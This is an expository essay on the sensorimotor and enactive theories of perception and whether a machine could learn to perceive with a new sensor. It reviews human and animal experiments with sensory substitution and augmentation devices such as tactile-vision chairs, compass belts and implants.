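# Can an artificial agent learn to perceive with a new sensor? The sensorimotor theory of perception applied to machines

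## What the sensorimotor and enactive theories claim

The sensorimotor theory of perception holds that perceiving is an activity. An agent perceives by exploring its surroundings, using practical knowledge of how its movements change the signals from its senses. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë gave the theory its best-known statement in 2001. They contrasted it with a common view in vision science, that the brain builds an internal model of the scene and the activation of this model produces the experience of seeing. The enactive approach is older and broader. The neuroscientist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) as part of a general account of how living beings come to have a world through what they do.

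Engineers can fit a robot with sensors that no animal has. If perceiving is the skilled use of regularities between movement and signal, then the kind of sensor should not matter, and an agent could learn to perceive with a new sensor. A sensor is new to an agent if the agent has neither a built-in nor a learned interpretation of its signals. Experiments can only partly settle whether any machine can learn to perceive with such a sensor, because the answer also depends on what perceiving requires, and the sensorimotor and enactive theories disagree about that.

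### The vessel with scrambled controls

*A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) introduces its theory with a thought experiment. Engineers are steering a remote-controlled underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the connections in the control cable. The screens, lights and dials stop making sense, and the buttons and levers no longer have their usual effects. But the engineers can still press one button at a time and watch how the panel changes. From the structure of these changes, they should be able to deduce which buttons drive which motions, which lights carry information from the sensors outside the hull, and which indicators belong to the sensors on the vessel's tentacles.

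O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain is in much the same position. Nothing about a nerve impulse from the retina marks it as visual, and nothing about a motor neuron marks it as one that turns the eye. Neurons differ in size, firing pattern and place in the cortex, but none of these differences makes a signal visual or tactile by itself. Vision differs from touch and hearing in the rules that govern how the signals change when the agent moves.

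An agent with an unlabelled sensor faces the same kind of problem as the engineers with the tangled cable, but it may know much less than they do. The engineers know that they are steering a vessel, that it has cameras and arms, and that it moves in three dimensions around solid objects. They only have to match functions they understand to wires they do not. A naive agent, one that starts with no knowledge of its sensors, its body or space, would have to discover that positions and objects exist. The example therefore makes it plausible that an agent could match unlabelled signals to functions it already understands, but it does not show that a naive agent could discover positions and objects.

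### Two kinds of sensorimotor contingency

A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful relation between what an agent does and how its sensory signals change as a result. O'Regan and Noë took the idea mainly from the brain researcher Donald MacKay, who illustrated it in the 1960s with a blind person holding a bottle. The skin receptors soon adapt, so at any one moment the hand may be sending the brain very little. The person still feels a bottle because the brain is ready for how the sensations would change if the hand moved: sliding slightly would bring the smoothness of glass, moving up would narrow the grip at the neck, and moving down would bring the rough edge of the paper label.

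O'Regan and Noë divide these regularities into two kinds. The first, apparatus-related contingencies, are due to the sensor and the body themselves. When the eye rotates, the image on the retina shifts and distorts in a way that depends on the eye's shape and optics. The image expands when the body moves forward and contracts when the body moves back, and a blink makes the stimulation uniform. In hearing, eye movements and blinks have no effect, a turn of the head changes the difference in timing between the two ears, and a step toward a source mainly changes loudness and hardly affects pitch.

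Object-related contingencies depend on the object the agent is exploring. The eye sees only the front of a solid object, and as the viewer walks around it, some parts come into view and others disappear. Its image shrinks with distance. O'Regan and Noë even identify the visual quality of a shape with the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. People who have always seen take these laws for granted, but one patient, blind from birth with cataracts until surgery, was surprised that a round coin changed shape so drastically when it turned. The object-related laws also connect the senses, since a hand can explore the same shape, although it can close around the whole object and has no point of view.

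The straight line is their clearest example, and the most important one for unlabelled sensors. When the eye looks at a long straight line and then moves upward, off it, the line's image on the retina becomes curved, and the active region in the visual cortex changes from a fat packet with tapering ends into a thin banana shape. If seeing meant having a picture in the brain, some mechanism would have to correct this distortion before the line could look straight. When the eye instead moves along the line, every receptor that lay under the line's image before the movement still lies under it afterwards, so the stimulation does not change.

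Let R(p) be the set of receptors that the line stimulates when the eye points in direction p, and let d be a movement along the line, which for simplicity has no ends. Then R(p + d) = R(p). Let c be the code that turns stimulated receptors into brain activity. As long as c stays fixed, c(R(p + d)) = c(R(p)), whatever c is. Movement along the line would leave the brain's activity unchanged even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve, corrugated the retina or ruined the optics of the eye.

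An agent that cannot read its own signals could therefore still detect this property of a line, provided that it can move and compare signals. Moving along the line leaves the signal unchanged, while moving across it changes the signal a great deal. The agent needs both effects to identify the line, because a blank wall also leaves the signal unchanged whichever way the eye moves. The code must also stay the same while the agent explores, which a drifting or faulty sensor would prevent.

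### Why the senses differ

In 1838 the physiologist Johannes Müller proposed what became known as the doctrine of specific nerve energies. In its modern form, the doctrine holds that a sensation is visual because it travels along particular nerves from the retina to a particular region of the cortex. O'Regan and Noë think most scientists are content with some variant of this view. They object that even if the neurons of the visual pathway use a special transmitter, or the visual cortex performs a special calculation, this does not explain why that transmitter or calculation should go with seeing rather than hearing.

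According to the sensorimotor theory, the senses differ in the laws of sensorimotor contingency that govern them. Riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle because the rider does different things and different things happen in return, so there is no need to suppose a hidden essence of horse riding. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, apply the same reasoning within a single sense. For them, to feel that a sponge is soft is to know, in a practical way, that it will yield when pressed, and this requires no softness detectors in the fingertips. They argue that one can always imagine the neural process that accompanies softness occurring with a feeling of hardness, but that nobody can imagine pressing something, having it yield and feeling hardness. This last claim is doubtful, because a sceptic who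 can imagine brain activity without its usual feeling may be able to do the same for pressing and yielding.

If sensorimotor laws determine what makes each sense what it is, then any channel that delivers stimulation under the laws of vision should support something like seeing, whatever receptors and nerves it uses. O'Regan and Noë draw this conclusion for devices that turn camera images into vibrations on the skin, writing that the route through the skin "should be irrelevant, providing the stimulation obeys the required sensorimotor laws". They do not expect the result to be identical to ordinary sight, because these devices lack colour and stereoscopic depth and have very poor resolution, so the laws differ. On this view, it does not matter what a sensor is made of or where it connects, but it still matters how much the sensor can detect.

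The same reasoning extends to sensors that imitate no human sense. The signals from a device that detects magnetic north change with movement according to their own laws, and the theory predicts that an agent that mastered those laws would have a new kind of sense. Success with skin vision supports this bolder prediction only in part, because the camera signals sent to the skin still follow many of the laws of sight.

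O'Regan and Noë acknowledge that they do not offer their experimental evidence as a test in the everyday sense. They call the theory a general framework, compare it with Michael Faraday's idea of a field of force, and say that no one can verify a framework directly. The prediction about new sensors is therefore unusually useful, because an agent that demonstrably mastered the laws of a new sensor and still perceived nothing with it would be hard to reconcile with the framework. However, such a test would need a way to establish mastery without already assuming perception.

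### What a perceiver must have

O'Regan and Noë state their conditions for vision, but the conditions also apply to other senses. The first is that the agent must explore its environment in a way governed by both kinds of contingency. People can recognise familiar pictures flashed too briefly for an eye movement, which seems to contradict this condition. O'Regan and Noë respond with an experiment by Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan, in which observers had to learn three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters while a computer removed the symbol as soon as their eyes moved. The observers needed hundreds of trials, and afterwards they often failed to recognise the same symbols when these fell as little as half a degree from the trained spot on the retina. This shows that learning without exploration is slow and narrow, but not that it is impossible.

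The agent must also have mastery of the contingencies, a practical knowledge that can't be put into words. Hardly anyone could describe how the image of a convex surface changes as the eye moves over it. Yet people notice at once when the contingencies change, as when new glasses make the scene distort with each turn of the head.

To perceive something, an agent must be currently exercising the relevant part of its mastery. Stored mastery is not enough, because everyone has mastered the look of many things that are not in front of them. Someone who knows how to track a plane, for example, sees one only while exercising that knowledge.

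According to O'Regan and Noë, "a creature (or a machine for that matter)" is visually aware only if it also uses its exercise of mastery for thought and planning. A driver deep in conversation steers correctly around the car ahead without noticing that it is red. With respect to that colour, they say, the driver is no different from an automatic pilot. The driver becomes aware of the red by thinking about it, mentioning it or letting it influence a decision. Awareness therefore comes in degrees, depending on how many features of the scene enter into the agent's planning. Nerves and life are not among the four conditions, but whether a machine that met all four would have experiences is a separate dispute.

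O'Regan and Noë explain mastery with the example of a missile that homes in on an enemy airplane. When the missile turns left, the image of its target shifts to the right, and when the missile slows down, the image shrinks in a predictable way. A guidance system that copes with these changes and stays on course is, in their phrase, "tuned to" the contingencies of airplane tracking. If the system breaks down, its camera may still take in information about the scene, but the system no longer uses that information properly. Similarly, connecting a new sensor to a robot lets it receive a signal but does not yet give it mastery of that signal.

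Mastery is also relative to a purpose. If a fairground used the same guidance system for a ride, the system might need to make frightening lunges and sudden stops, which would be errors in a weapon. Different behaviour would count as mastery even though the hardware and camera were the same. To judge whether an agent has mastered a new sensor, we must first specify what the agent is supposed to do with it.

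O'Regan and Noë remark that even the broken missile has "a kind of ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies. In *Knowing what?*, the philosopher Daniel Hutto (2005) asks why this mastery should be called ineffectual. The broken missile still responds to its signals in some regular way, so one could equally say that it has effective mastery of different laws. An observer cannot tell which missile is in error just by comparing the working one with the broken one, however closely. The observer also needs independent grounds for how the system ought to respond, which for an artefact come from its designers.

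Hutto would rather drop the talk of mastery altogether. A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without having mastered it, and lungs breathe without know-how. When O'Regan and Noë write that the brain "judges" or "assumes" something about an object, Hutto thinks they are moving back toward explaining perception by knowledge of facts, which they meant to avoid. He keeps their claim that sensorimotor contingencies shape the character of experience. For natural systems, he takes the standard of success from their biological functions.

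The complaint about vocabulary is not very damaging, since one can read mastery as an ability that shows in what the agent does. The question of where the standard for mastery comes from is more serious. In O'Regan and Noë's own fairground example, the missile goes from success to failure when its owner changes.

### The enactive approach

Varela, Thompson and Rosch define enaction as "a history of structural coupling that brings forth a world". Structural coupling is repeated interaction between two systems, here an organism and its environment, that leaves them fitted to each other. In their view, perception consists in action guided by perception, and the structures of thought develop from the recurring patterns of sensing and moving that make this guidance possible.

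Varela and his co-authors describe the mind as "bringing forth a world". They reject both the idea that minds create their surroundings and the idea that the mind simply recovers a world already divided into objects. The straight line illustrates their position. *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* (Thompson, 2025) points out that, in O'Regan and Noë's theory, what counts as straight for a perceiver is a pattern in the loop between movement and stimulation. The ecological psychologist James Gibson had also explained perception through what stays constant as an animal moves, but he thought the constant pattern belonged to the light, so an animal could pick it up just as well while being carried. Thompson holds that the perceiver's own action helps to make the pattern what it is.

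So far the enactive approach and the sensorimotor theory agree, but the enactive approach adds an account of the agent. Its central notion is autonomy. An autonomous system is, roughly, a network of processes that keeps itself going and marks itself off from its surroundings. This sense of autonomy is unrelated to whether a robot runs without an operator. Thompson (2005), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, follows Varela in giving two conditions for an autonomous system. Its component processes must depend on one another to be produced and to be realised as a system, and together they must make the system a unit in whatever domain it exists.

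A living cell is the standard example. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane that encloses them, and without it they would disperse. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo later added that such systems are precarious, meaning that they run down unless they keep producing themselves, and that their separate processes would also run down without the network. Thompson sees a more complex form of autonomy in animals with nervous systems, where what the animal senses and how it moves depend on each other.

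Autonomy gives rise to sense-making, in which an agent treats its surroundings as good, bad or irrelevant for itself, by standards that come from its own organisation. Thompson's example is a bacterium in a sugar solution, which tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which its exposure to sugar increases, and then swims that way. Receptors in its membrane register the concentration and its rotating flagella drive it forward, so movement and sensing form a loop, much as they do in the missile. But the bacterium's loop serves its own upkeep. Sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that needs it, although it would still be a molecule if there were no bacteria. Varela called the meaning that the environment gains in this way a "surplus of significance".

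### Where the two theories part

Thompson contrasts the bacterium with O'Regan and Noë's missile, which neither produces nor maintains itself and senses nothing that bears on its own continued existence. He therefore holds that the missile has no genuine mastery, and that its "sensorimotor knowledge" is only attributed to it by an observer. On this view, the bacterium's own organisation sets the standard for what counts as an error, whereas the missile's standard comes only from the people who built or bought it.

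Degenaar and O'Regan (2015) defend the other side in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*. They concede that the missile has no perceptual experience, only a "sensing capacity", which they regard as an objective property of the system that shows in how it responds when the target moves. Perceivers, by contrast, can use their sensing capacities in a broad range of situations and express them in a broad range of behaviour. Degenaar and O'Regan admit that it may be impossible to draw a precise line between perceivers and other systems, but they see no need to look beyond perceptual capacities and the behaviour that expresses them. In their view, if life processes matter to perceptual consciousness, they matter through their effect on those capacities, just as a scaffold may be necessary for building a stone bridge without being part of it.

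The disagreement depends largely on whether breadth can play the role that Thompson gives to autonomy. Thompson could reply that a machine given a thousand purposes by its designers has no more purposes of its own than a machine given one. Degenaar and O'Regan can answer that a capacity does not depend on whose purpose it serves. Their comparison with cycling supports this, since someone who stays upright on a bicycle over rough ground can cycle, whatever the reason for the trip. The comparison is persuasive for skills but less so for perceptual meaning, because sucrose seems to be food only for something that eats.

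Taraborelli and Mossio (2008), in *On the relation between the enactive and the sensorimotor approach to perception*, judge the sensorimotor and enactive theories fully compatible in what they say about perception itself. The theories differ in the constraints they put on the perceiver. The sensorimotor theory could apply to many kinds of artificial system. The enactive approach requires a living system, or at least one with all the relevant properties of a living system, so an unusual kind of machine might qualify. On O'Regan's account, a robot that steered skilfully by a new sensor would be well on the way to perceiving with it. Thompson would also ask whether anything the sensor registered was good or bad for the robot itself.

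### Noë's *Action in Perception*

Noë's book *Action in Perception* (2004) falls between these positions, but is closer to O'Regan's than its vocabulary suggests. Noë calls his view "the enactive approach". In a note to *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), a lightly amended version of the book's first chapter, he says that he borrows the word from Varela and Thompson but does not use it in exactly their sense. He also says that his view is essentially the sensorimotor contingency theory. Its central claim is that the ability to perceive consists partly in sensorimotor knowledge. It does not require the perceiver to produce or maintain itself. Noë also long resisted the talk of bringing forth worlds ("We make experience, not the world"), but Thompson reports that by 2021 Noë had come to think the difference was not so great.

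Noë requires more of the body than the examples of the vessel and the missile suggest. Knowing that the retinal image shifts left when the eye moves right is knowledge about eyes, and only a creature with something like eyes can have it. Noë writes, "To perceive like us, it follows, you must have a body like ours." The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called this sensorimotor chauvinism. Noë replies that the similarity comes in degrees. Experience with another sensor will resemble vision to the extent that the sensor supports the same patterns of dependence between movement and stimulation. With this reply, Noë can keep the prediction about new sensors, but it also means that a robot with an unfamiliar body might perceive without perceiving anything the way people do. Noë is more doubtful about computers. He writes that considerations of this kind may rule out a suitably programmed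 computer having an intelligence like ours, "if not in principle, then certainly in practice".

Noë also distinguishes sensorimotor knowledge from the use of sight to guide movement. A patient known as D.F. had brain damage that impaired her recognition of objects. When she reached for blocks of different widths, she adjusted her grip correctly, but she could not indicate those widths with her finger and thumb when asked to judge them. Some critics take such cases to show that seeing and acting are separate abilities. Noë answers that using visual information to guide a movement does not establish normal sensorimotor knowledge. This answer defends his theory against the case but somewhat weakens the missile example, which relied on successful tracking to show mastery.

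Noë's most useful idea for the problem of new sensors is experiential blindness, in which a person receives sensory stimulation but cannot perceive with it because they lack sensorimotor knowledge. He finds it in people who gain the use of their eyes late in life. When the bandages came off after surgery to restore his sight, a patient known as S.B. turned toward a voice and saw a blur, which he took for a face only because he knew that voices come from faces. Noë grants that long disuse may instead have damaged such patients' visual systems and made the sensations themselves abnormal.

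Noë therefore adds the case of people who put on distorting prism glasses. Their eyes are healthy and the light reaching them is still in sharp focus, but their movements no longer affect it in the usual way. One wearer in the psychologist Ivo Kohler's experiments reported that walls suddenly slanted, trucks bent and a road arched like a wave. Noë describes this as a partial failure to see, not as seeing differently. The wearer did recognise the trucks and houses, so "distorted sight" seems at least as fair a description. Either way, healthy eyes and a sharp image were not enough for normal perception once movement no longer changed the stimulation in the familiar way.

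## People and animals given a new sense

Researchers can test the sensorimotor theory's prediction about new sensors on people, who can say what they experience, and on animals, which can show new skills. A machine's report would be much weaker evidence, because its makers could train it to give the same report whatever its sensor did. Studies of people and animals are therefore the best available guide to what success would look like in a machine.

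### A camera connected to the skin

Sensory substitution delivers the information of one sense through another. The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco announced the best-known device of this kind in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), a two-page paper in *Nature*. They meant the device both as a practical aid for blind people and as a way to study how the nervous system processes incoming signals. A year later, *Seeing with the skin*, by White, Saunders and colleagues, described the apparatus and its first users more fully.

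The user sat in a dental chair whose back held 400 vibrators, arranged in a 20 by 20 grid about ten inches square. Each vibrator buzzed whenever one particular region of a television camera's field of view was lit. The user aimed the camera by turning two wheels on its tripod and could also zoom. The researchers tested 25 people who had been blind from birth, 5 who had lost their sight later in childhood and more than 50 sighted people, though not everyone did every task.

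Users could do some tasks almost immediately, such as centring a white disc or describing how a stripe moved. Telling a circle, a square and a triangle apart was harder, and this task most clearly shows the benefit of controlling the camera. With the camera fixed and no feedback, users were still close to chance after 60 trials. When the researchers corrected their mistakes, users reached 60% accuracy after 54 trials and took about six seconds to answer. When users received corrections and could also sweep the camera over the shapes, they reached 100% within the same number of trials and answered in a second or less.

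Seven people who had been blind from birth each spent more than 40 hours in the chair and learned to identify about 25 everyday things, including a coffee cup and a telephone. A new object could take 15 minutes of exploration at first, but by its fifth appearance they often recognised it within ten seconds. They also learned new objects faster as they came to know more of them. They could describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when the ones in front partly hid the ones behind. One of them was a psychologist who had taught students for years that an object takes up more of the visual field as it comes closer. He first experienced this in the chair, when the pattern on his back grew as an object approached the camera.

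The device had clear limits. When experienced blind users had to say which way a checkerboard slanted, they were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average. Sighted people who looked at the same display on a screen scored 97% and took 2.8 seconds. White and colleagues blamed the coarse grid and the slow hand wheels more than the skin, and they were cautiously optimistic about better models. But according to Loomis, Klatzky and Giudice (2016), nobody has produced a general-purpose device for turning vision into touch or sound that is reliable enough for everyday life. Developers now mostly aim at particular tasks, such as walking around obstacles.

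### Taking the signal to be about the world

Controlling the camera also changed what users said they felt. With a fixed camera they described feelings on their backs, but when they moved it themselves they described objects in front of them. Perceiving a signal as something out in the world, instead of something at the sensor or on the skin, is called distal attribution. White and colleagues suggested that it depends on the input shifting in precise step with the user's own movements of the sensor. They said it was plausible that this condition was both necessary and sufficient for experiencing a stable outside world.

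Users also did not notice that the grid was uneven. Its two middle columns were at least twice as far apart as the others, so a stripe crossing the camera's view at a steady speed jumped across a gap on the skin, but users felt it move smoothly. This fits O'Regan and Noë's argument about the straight line, in which the layout of the receptors does not matter as long as it stays fixed.

The evidence for distal attribution comes mostly from users' own reports. Philosophers most often cite Guarniero, a trained user who wrote that "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back". Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, point out that Guarniero was a philosophy student, and so hardly a naive participant, and that his account needs support from controlled measurements. Guarniero also said that the objects had a top and a bottom but no depth, which fits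 poorly with the finding that other users could judge how objects were arranged in depth.

Even if the reports are accurate, they do not show why moving the camera matters. Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that users must move it themselves to gain practical knowledge of the new sensorimotor contingencies. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, proposes instead that the perceptual system infers the most probable cause of the signal. A buzzing pattern on the back normally means that something is touching the back, so a user needs evidence to overturn that assumption.

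In Bayesian terms, let s be the pattern on the skin and m the camera's known movement. Let D be the hypothesis that a distant scene causes the pattern, and T the hypothesis that something touching the skin causes it. If the movement by itself favours neither hypothesis, then

P(D | s, m) / P(T | s, m) = [P(s | m, D) / P(s | m, T)] × [P(D) / P(T)].

The last ratio is very small at first, because touch is by far the more familiar cause. With a fixed camera, both hypotheses explain the pattern about equally well, so the first ratio on the right stays near 1 and touch remains the more probable cause. When the camera moves and the pattern shifts in step with it, touch explains the pattern poorly, and the other hypothesis can become more probable. Briscoe adds that users must know where the camera points relative to their own body, since otherwise they cannot use the image to locate an object.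 Moving the camera by hand gives them that information, but in principle they could get it another way.

An experiment by Siegle and Warren fits this account. They attached one light sensor to a person's finger and one vibrating motor to the person's back, and the motor ran whenever the finger pointed at a lamp. By sweeping an arm, participants learned to judge how far away the lamp was. They could triangulate the distance from the angles of the arm when the vibration started and stopped.

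The two explanations lead to different predictions for a person who does not control the camera but always knows where it points. Briscoe expects distal attribution to be possible for such a person, whereas Hurley and Noë expect it to fail for lack of practice. The chair experiments cannot show which prediction is right, because fixing the camera removed both the practice and the changing information about its position. The difference matters for robots, which usually have a record of where their cameras point even if they have learned nothing from moving them.

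People can get a lot of information from a very poor signal by moving. *Sensorimotor strategies for recognizing geometrical shapes* (Bermejo, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2015) describes a French system called TACTOS, in which a blindfolded person moves a stylus over a tablet and feels a vibration whenever the cursor is on a black part of a hidden figure. The signal at any moment is only on or off, so it contains no shape, yet people can recognise simple figures after a little training. When Gapenne and colleagues replaced the vibration with a beep or a flash, neither people's performance on this task nor the way they explored changed significantly.

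Bermejo and colleagues then tracked the movements of beginners using three devices that turn shapes into sound: a headset that buzzed when the wearer's head pointed at an invisible shape, a system called the vOICe that converts camera images into changing tones, and a hand-held echolocation tool. The participants' sweeping movements differed between devices, but with all three they explored around the border of the shape. The researchers link the differences to apparatus-related contingencies and the common pattern to object-related ones. However, participants with the buzzing headset knew in advance which four shapes might appear, so they may have worked out the answer by elimination.

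### A belt that signals north

Sensory augmentation gives a perceiver information that none of its natural senses supplies, so it is a stronger test of the theory than the dental chair was. The feelSpace belt, developed at the University of Osnabrück, contains a compass and a ring of 30 small vibrating elements. The vibration always marks magnetic north, so when the wearer turns right, it moves left around the waist.

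König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, asked nine young adults to wear the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks. Five controls wore no belt. Both groups practised finding their way outdoors for about an hour and a half a day and paid attention to how they perceived space. The researchers derived four predictions from the sensorimotor theory. Wearers should learn the signal as a practical skill, which should show in their sleep. Their brain activity should change in areas for movement as well as touch. They should navigate better, and they should come to experience space and the belt's signal differently.

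The sleep recordings gave partial support. Earlier research had linked learning practical skills to more REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. In the belt group, REM sleep increased in the first night after training began (p = 0.037) and returned to its starting level by the end of the seven weeks. The controls showed no significant change. König and colleagues had also expected stronger brain waves in the range of 12 to 16 hertz, but these became weaker in the belt group. They attributed the drop to increased sensorimotor processing, citing a similar finding from a sensory substitution experiment. Since they gave this explanation after seeing the result, the drop should not count as a successful prediction. The rise in REM sleep is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a first day in a buzzing belt is unusual in many ways and the controls experienced nothing comparably new.

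For the brain scans, all participants wore a version of the belt while they watched a simple virtual scene and tried to keep track of their starting point. After the seven weeks, activity was lower in the premotor cortex and the supplementary motor area, which help to plan movements. The secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, had responded more strongly when the belt was on, but only before training. König and colleagues think these changes may mean the brain was handling the task more efficiently. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how their activity changed between scans, so repeating the task in the scanner could explain the changes just as well as the belt could.

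The navigation test produced no significant gain. Participants walked along curving paths about 20 metres long while memorising numbers, and then had to return to the start. The researchers suggest that the balance organs of the inner ear are enough for such short walks. An earlier belt study with simpler paths had found an improvement, as had a study in which one person who lost their sight late in life did a larger-scale pointing task.

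The clearest results came from the wearers' own accounts. On a five-point scale, their ratings of how well they perceived spatial relations rose by 0.11 points a week, compared with 0.007 for the controls. Their ratings of how they perceived the belt's signal rose fastest, by 0.24 points a week. Eight of the nine wearers, and none of the controls, said they had developed a new perception of space. One wrote in the sixth week, "Space is getting wider and deeper", and explained that landmarks out of sight had become part of what they perceived. Another noticed that they had been using the signal without being aware of it.

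Wearers described being aware of where places lay in relation to each other and to themselves, and some said that objects now had a direction, as if a house faced north in the same way that it had a colour. They did not say that they felt the magnetic field, so if a new sensor succeeds, the perceiver may have very little to say about the sensor itself. But these reports came from nine highly motivated people who knew the belt was meant to change their perception of space. A control group wearing belts that vibrated at random would have shown how much of the change came from expectation.

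### Learning a virtual city

The same research group later tested navigation with more people in a larger space. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023) trained 27 people with the belt for six weeks. The trained group and 26 untrained controls then explored a virtual city for a total of two and a half hours over five sessions. The trained group wore their belts, which vibrated to mark north in the virtual city, while exploring and in all but one of the tests. The effect size r in the table runs from 0 to 1, with values around 0.1 considered small and those around 0.5 large.

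| Task | Belt during the test | Belt group's advantage (difference between medians) | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing north | off | 79.94° smaller error | 0.526 |
| Pointing to buildings | on | 9.83° smaller error | 0.101 |
| Putting buildings back: direction | on | 8.09° smaller error | at most 0.156 |
| Putting buildings back: which way they face | on | 27.63° smaller error | at most 0.156 |
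| Putting buildings back: distance | on | 21.70 m smaller error | at most 0.156 |
| Finding the way to a building | on | 43.89 s faster | 0.120 |

The largest effect is the least surprising, because nobody had told the controls where north was and they could do little but guess. It does show that the belt group had learned the direction of north in the city well enough to point to it from many places without the belt. The smaller effects matter more, since both groups had the same chance to learn where the buildings stood. The differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated thousands of trials from only 53 people as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

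Schmidt and colleagues think that earlier work missed such gains because it used small samples and short distances. That is plausible, but their design doesn't show what caused the improvement. Unlike the controls, the belt group had trained for six weeks and also had the signal while they explored the city and took most of the tests. The signal could have helped them without any training, as a compass helps a tourist draw a better map. To show that training had made the signal more than a compass, the researchers would have needed a group who received the belt for the first time in the virtual city.

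### A waterfall in the north

Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, dealt with this problem by switching the signal off before the test. They built headphones that track the direction of the head and connected them to a phone that plays the sound of a waterfall. The phone filters the sound as a person's head, ears and shoulders would, so that the waterfall always seems to come from magnetic north, whichever way the listener turns.

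In the first experiment, 23 blindfolded people sat on a motorised chair in the dark, and the researchers moved the waterfall sound by the wrong angle as the chair turned. When the chair turned 180 degrees, the sound moved by only 90 degrees in one condition and by 360 degrees in the other. Training lasted at most 45 minutes. Before and after training, the chair turned participants while they heard only white noise, and they then used a pointer to show how far they thought they had turned.

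Before training, participants' answers roughly followed the line E = a + bθ, where θ is the real turn and E is the estimate. With accurate perception, a would be 0 and b would be 1. After training with the compressed signal, b fell by 0.21. After training with the expanded signal, b did not change significantly, but a rose by 27.5 degrees, so participants overestimated every turn by more than before.

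Participants might have judged the turns by counting seconds, so a second experiment with 15 people varied the speed of the chair. It also cut training to 25 minutes. b fell by 0.41 after compressed training and rose by 0.27 after expanded training. Most of the change remained when participants came back for another session, typically five days later.

Schumann and O'Regan conclude that the signal had changed how people perceive their own rotation, since they could not have been interpreting a sound that was absent. This is better evidence than the belt wearers' reports, because the researchers could compare participants' answers with real turns. It is not conclusive, because participants learned during training that a half turn counted as a quarter turn or as a full one, and they may have applied this rule when using the pointer without feeling the turns any differently. The experiment also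 shows a new signal changing an existing sense, which is a weaker result than people gaining a new sense of north.

Schumann and O'Regan attribute the quick learning to the way they presented the signal. The waterfall sound followed the familiar laws of distant sounds, so listeners only had to learn that it stayed in the north. The belt's vibrations, by contrast, resemble nothing the skin naturally encounters. Schumann and O'Regan therefore distinguish lower-level contingencies, in the fine detail of the stimulation, from higher-level ones, such as the stable direction of north, and argue that perception requires mastery of both. This qualifies the claim that the kind of sensor does not matter. An arbitrary code could be a serious obstacle for an adult brain, whose early sensory areas may no longer adapt easily. A naive agent would be free of such fixed habits but would also lack familiar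 laws to build on.

A follow-up took the idea out of the laboratory, with disappointing results. In *Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?* (2022), Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues, including Schumann and O'Regan, built a device called the NaviEar, which plays the sound of wind loudest in the ear that faces north. Ten people trained with it for about five days while walking around Paris. The researchers reasoned that because people perceive without effort and cannot choose to stop, anyone who had come to perceive north should respond to the signal automatically. In one of their four tests, blindfolded participants walked a set path and tried to ignore a signal that might be false. If their response had become automatic, the false signal should have pulled them off course.

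Participants found the device easy to use, but their responses were not as automatic as the researchers required. This shows that people can use a new signal well before they meet a reasonable condition for perceiving with it. It does not rule out automatic use, because five days is short compared with the seven weeks of the belt study. Witzel and colleagues also stress that automaticity is necessary for perceiving with a new signal but not sufficient, since skilled reading is automatic too.

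### Rats with detectors in the brain

Animals cannot describe what a new signal is like, but they must learn to use it without any explanation. In 2013 Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis connected infrared detectors to the touch area of rats' brains, and the rats learned to find sources of infrared light, which they cannot normally see. Two years later, Norimoto and Ikegaya reported that blind rats used an implanted compass to navigate. Witzel and colleagues note that this compass gave directions relative to the head.

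These experiments show that an adult mammal can learn to use a foreign signal without verbal instruction, even when the signal bypasses the sense organs. They provide much less evidence about perception. A rat could learn that a tingle means "keep going this way" without taking the tingle to be about a light in the distance. Researchers who study a machine will face the same difficulty in inferring distal attribution from useful behaviour.

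### What trained users experience

The philosophers Ned Block and Jesse Prinz reject O'Regan and Noë's view that users of the dental chair have something like visual experience. According to Deroy and Auvray's summary of the debate, Block and Prinz hold that the experience remains one of touch, however much users learn to do with the chair. Other writers, including Auvray in earlier work, think users acquire a new way of perceiving that belongs to none of the familiar senses.

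All these views assume that using such a device is comparable to perceiving with an ordinary sense. Deroy and Auvray question this assumption and think that using the device is more like reading. Reading gives a person who already understands speech a second route to the same words, through marks on a page, but not a new sense. In the same way, they argue, a person who already knows about objects and space learns a code that gives access to this knowledge through the skin or the ears. With practice, the user decodes the signals quickly and effortlessly, as readers do, and stops noticing them individually.

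This comparison explains several findings. Users often need someone to explain the code to them, and they work more slowly than people who see or hear normally. No one has shown that users can follow several objects at once, as sighted people can. They identify a new object faster when it belongs to a category they have trained on, which suggests that they use their knowledge of categories. People using the NaviEar did not respond to it automatically, which also fits a stage at which they are still decoding the signal.

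Deroy and Auvray themselves say that the comparison works best for systems like the vOICe, in which pitch stands for height and loudness for brightness. The dental chair kept the spatial layout of the image, so its users had less of a code to learn. Some of them ducked when zooming in suddenly enlarged the pattern on their backs, and some sighted users spontaneously described two rotating rods as moving in depth the first time they felt them. Neither reaction seems much like decoding a message, although the users who ducked may only have been startled by the sudden spread of vibration. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, what people learn can carry over when the device is changed, for example by moving it to a different place on the body. That should be difficult for someone who has only memorised which pattern goes with which object.

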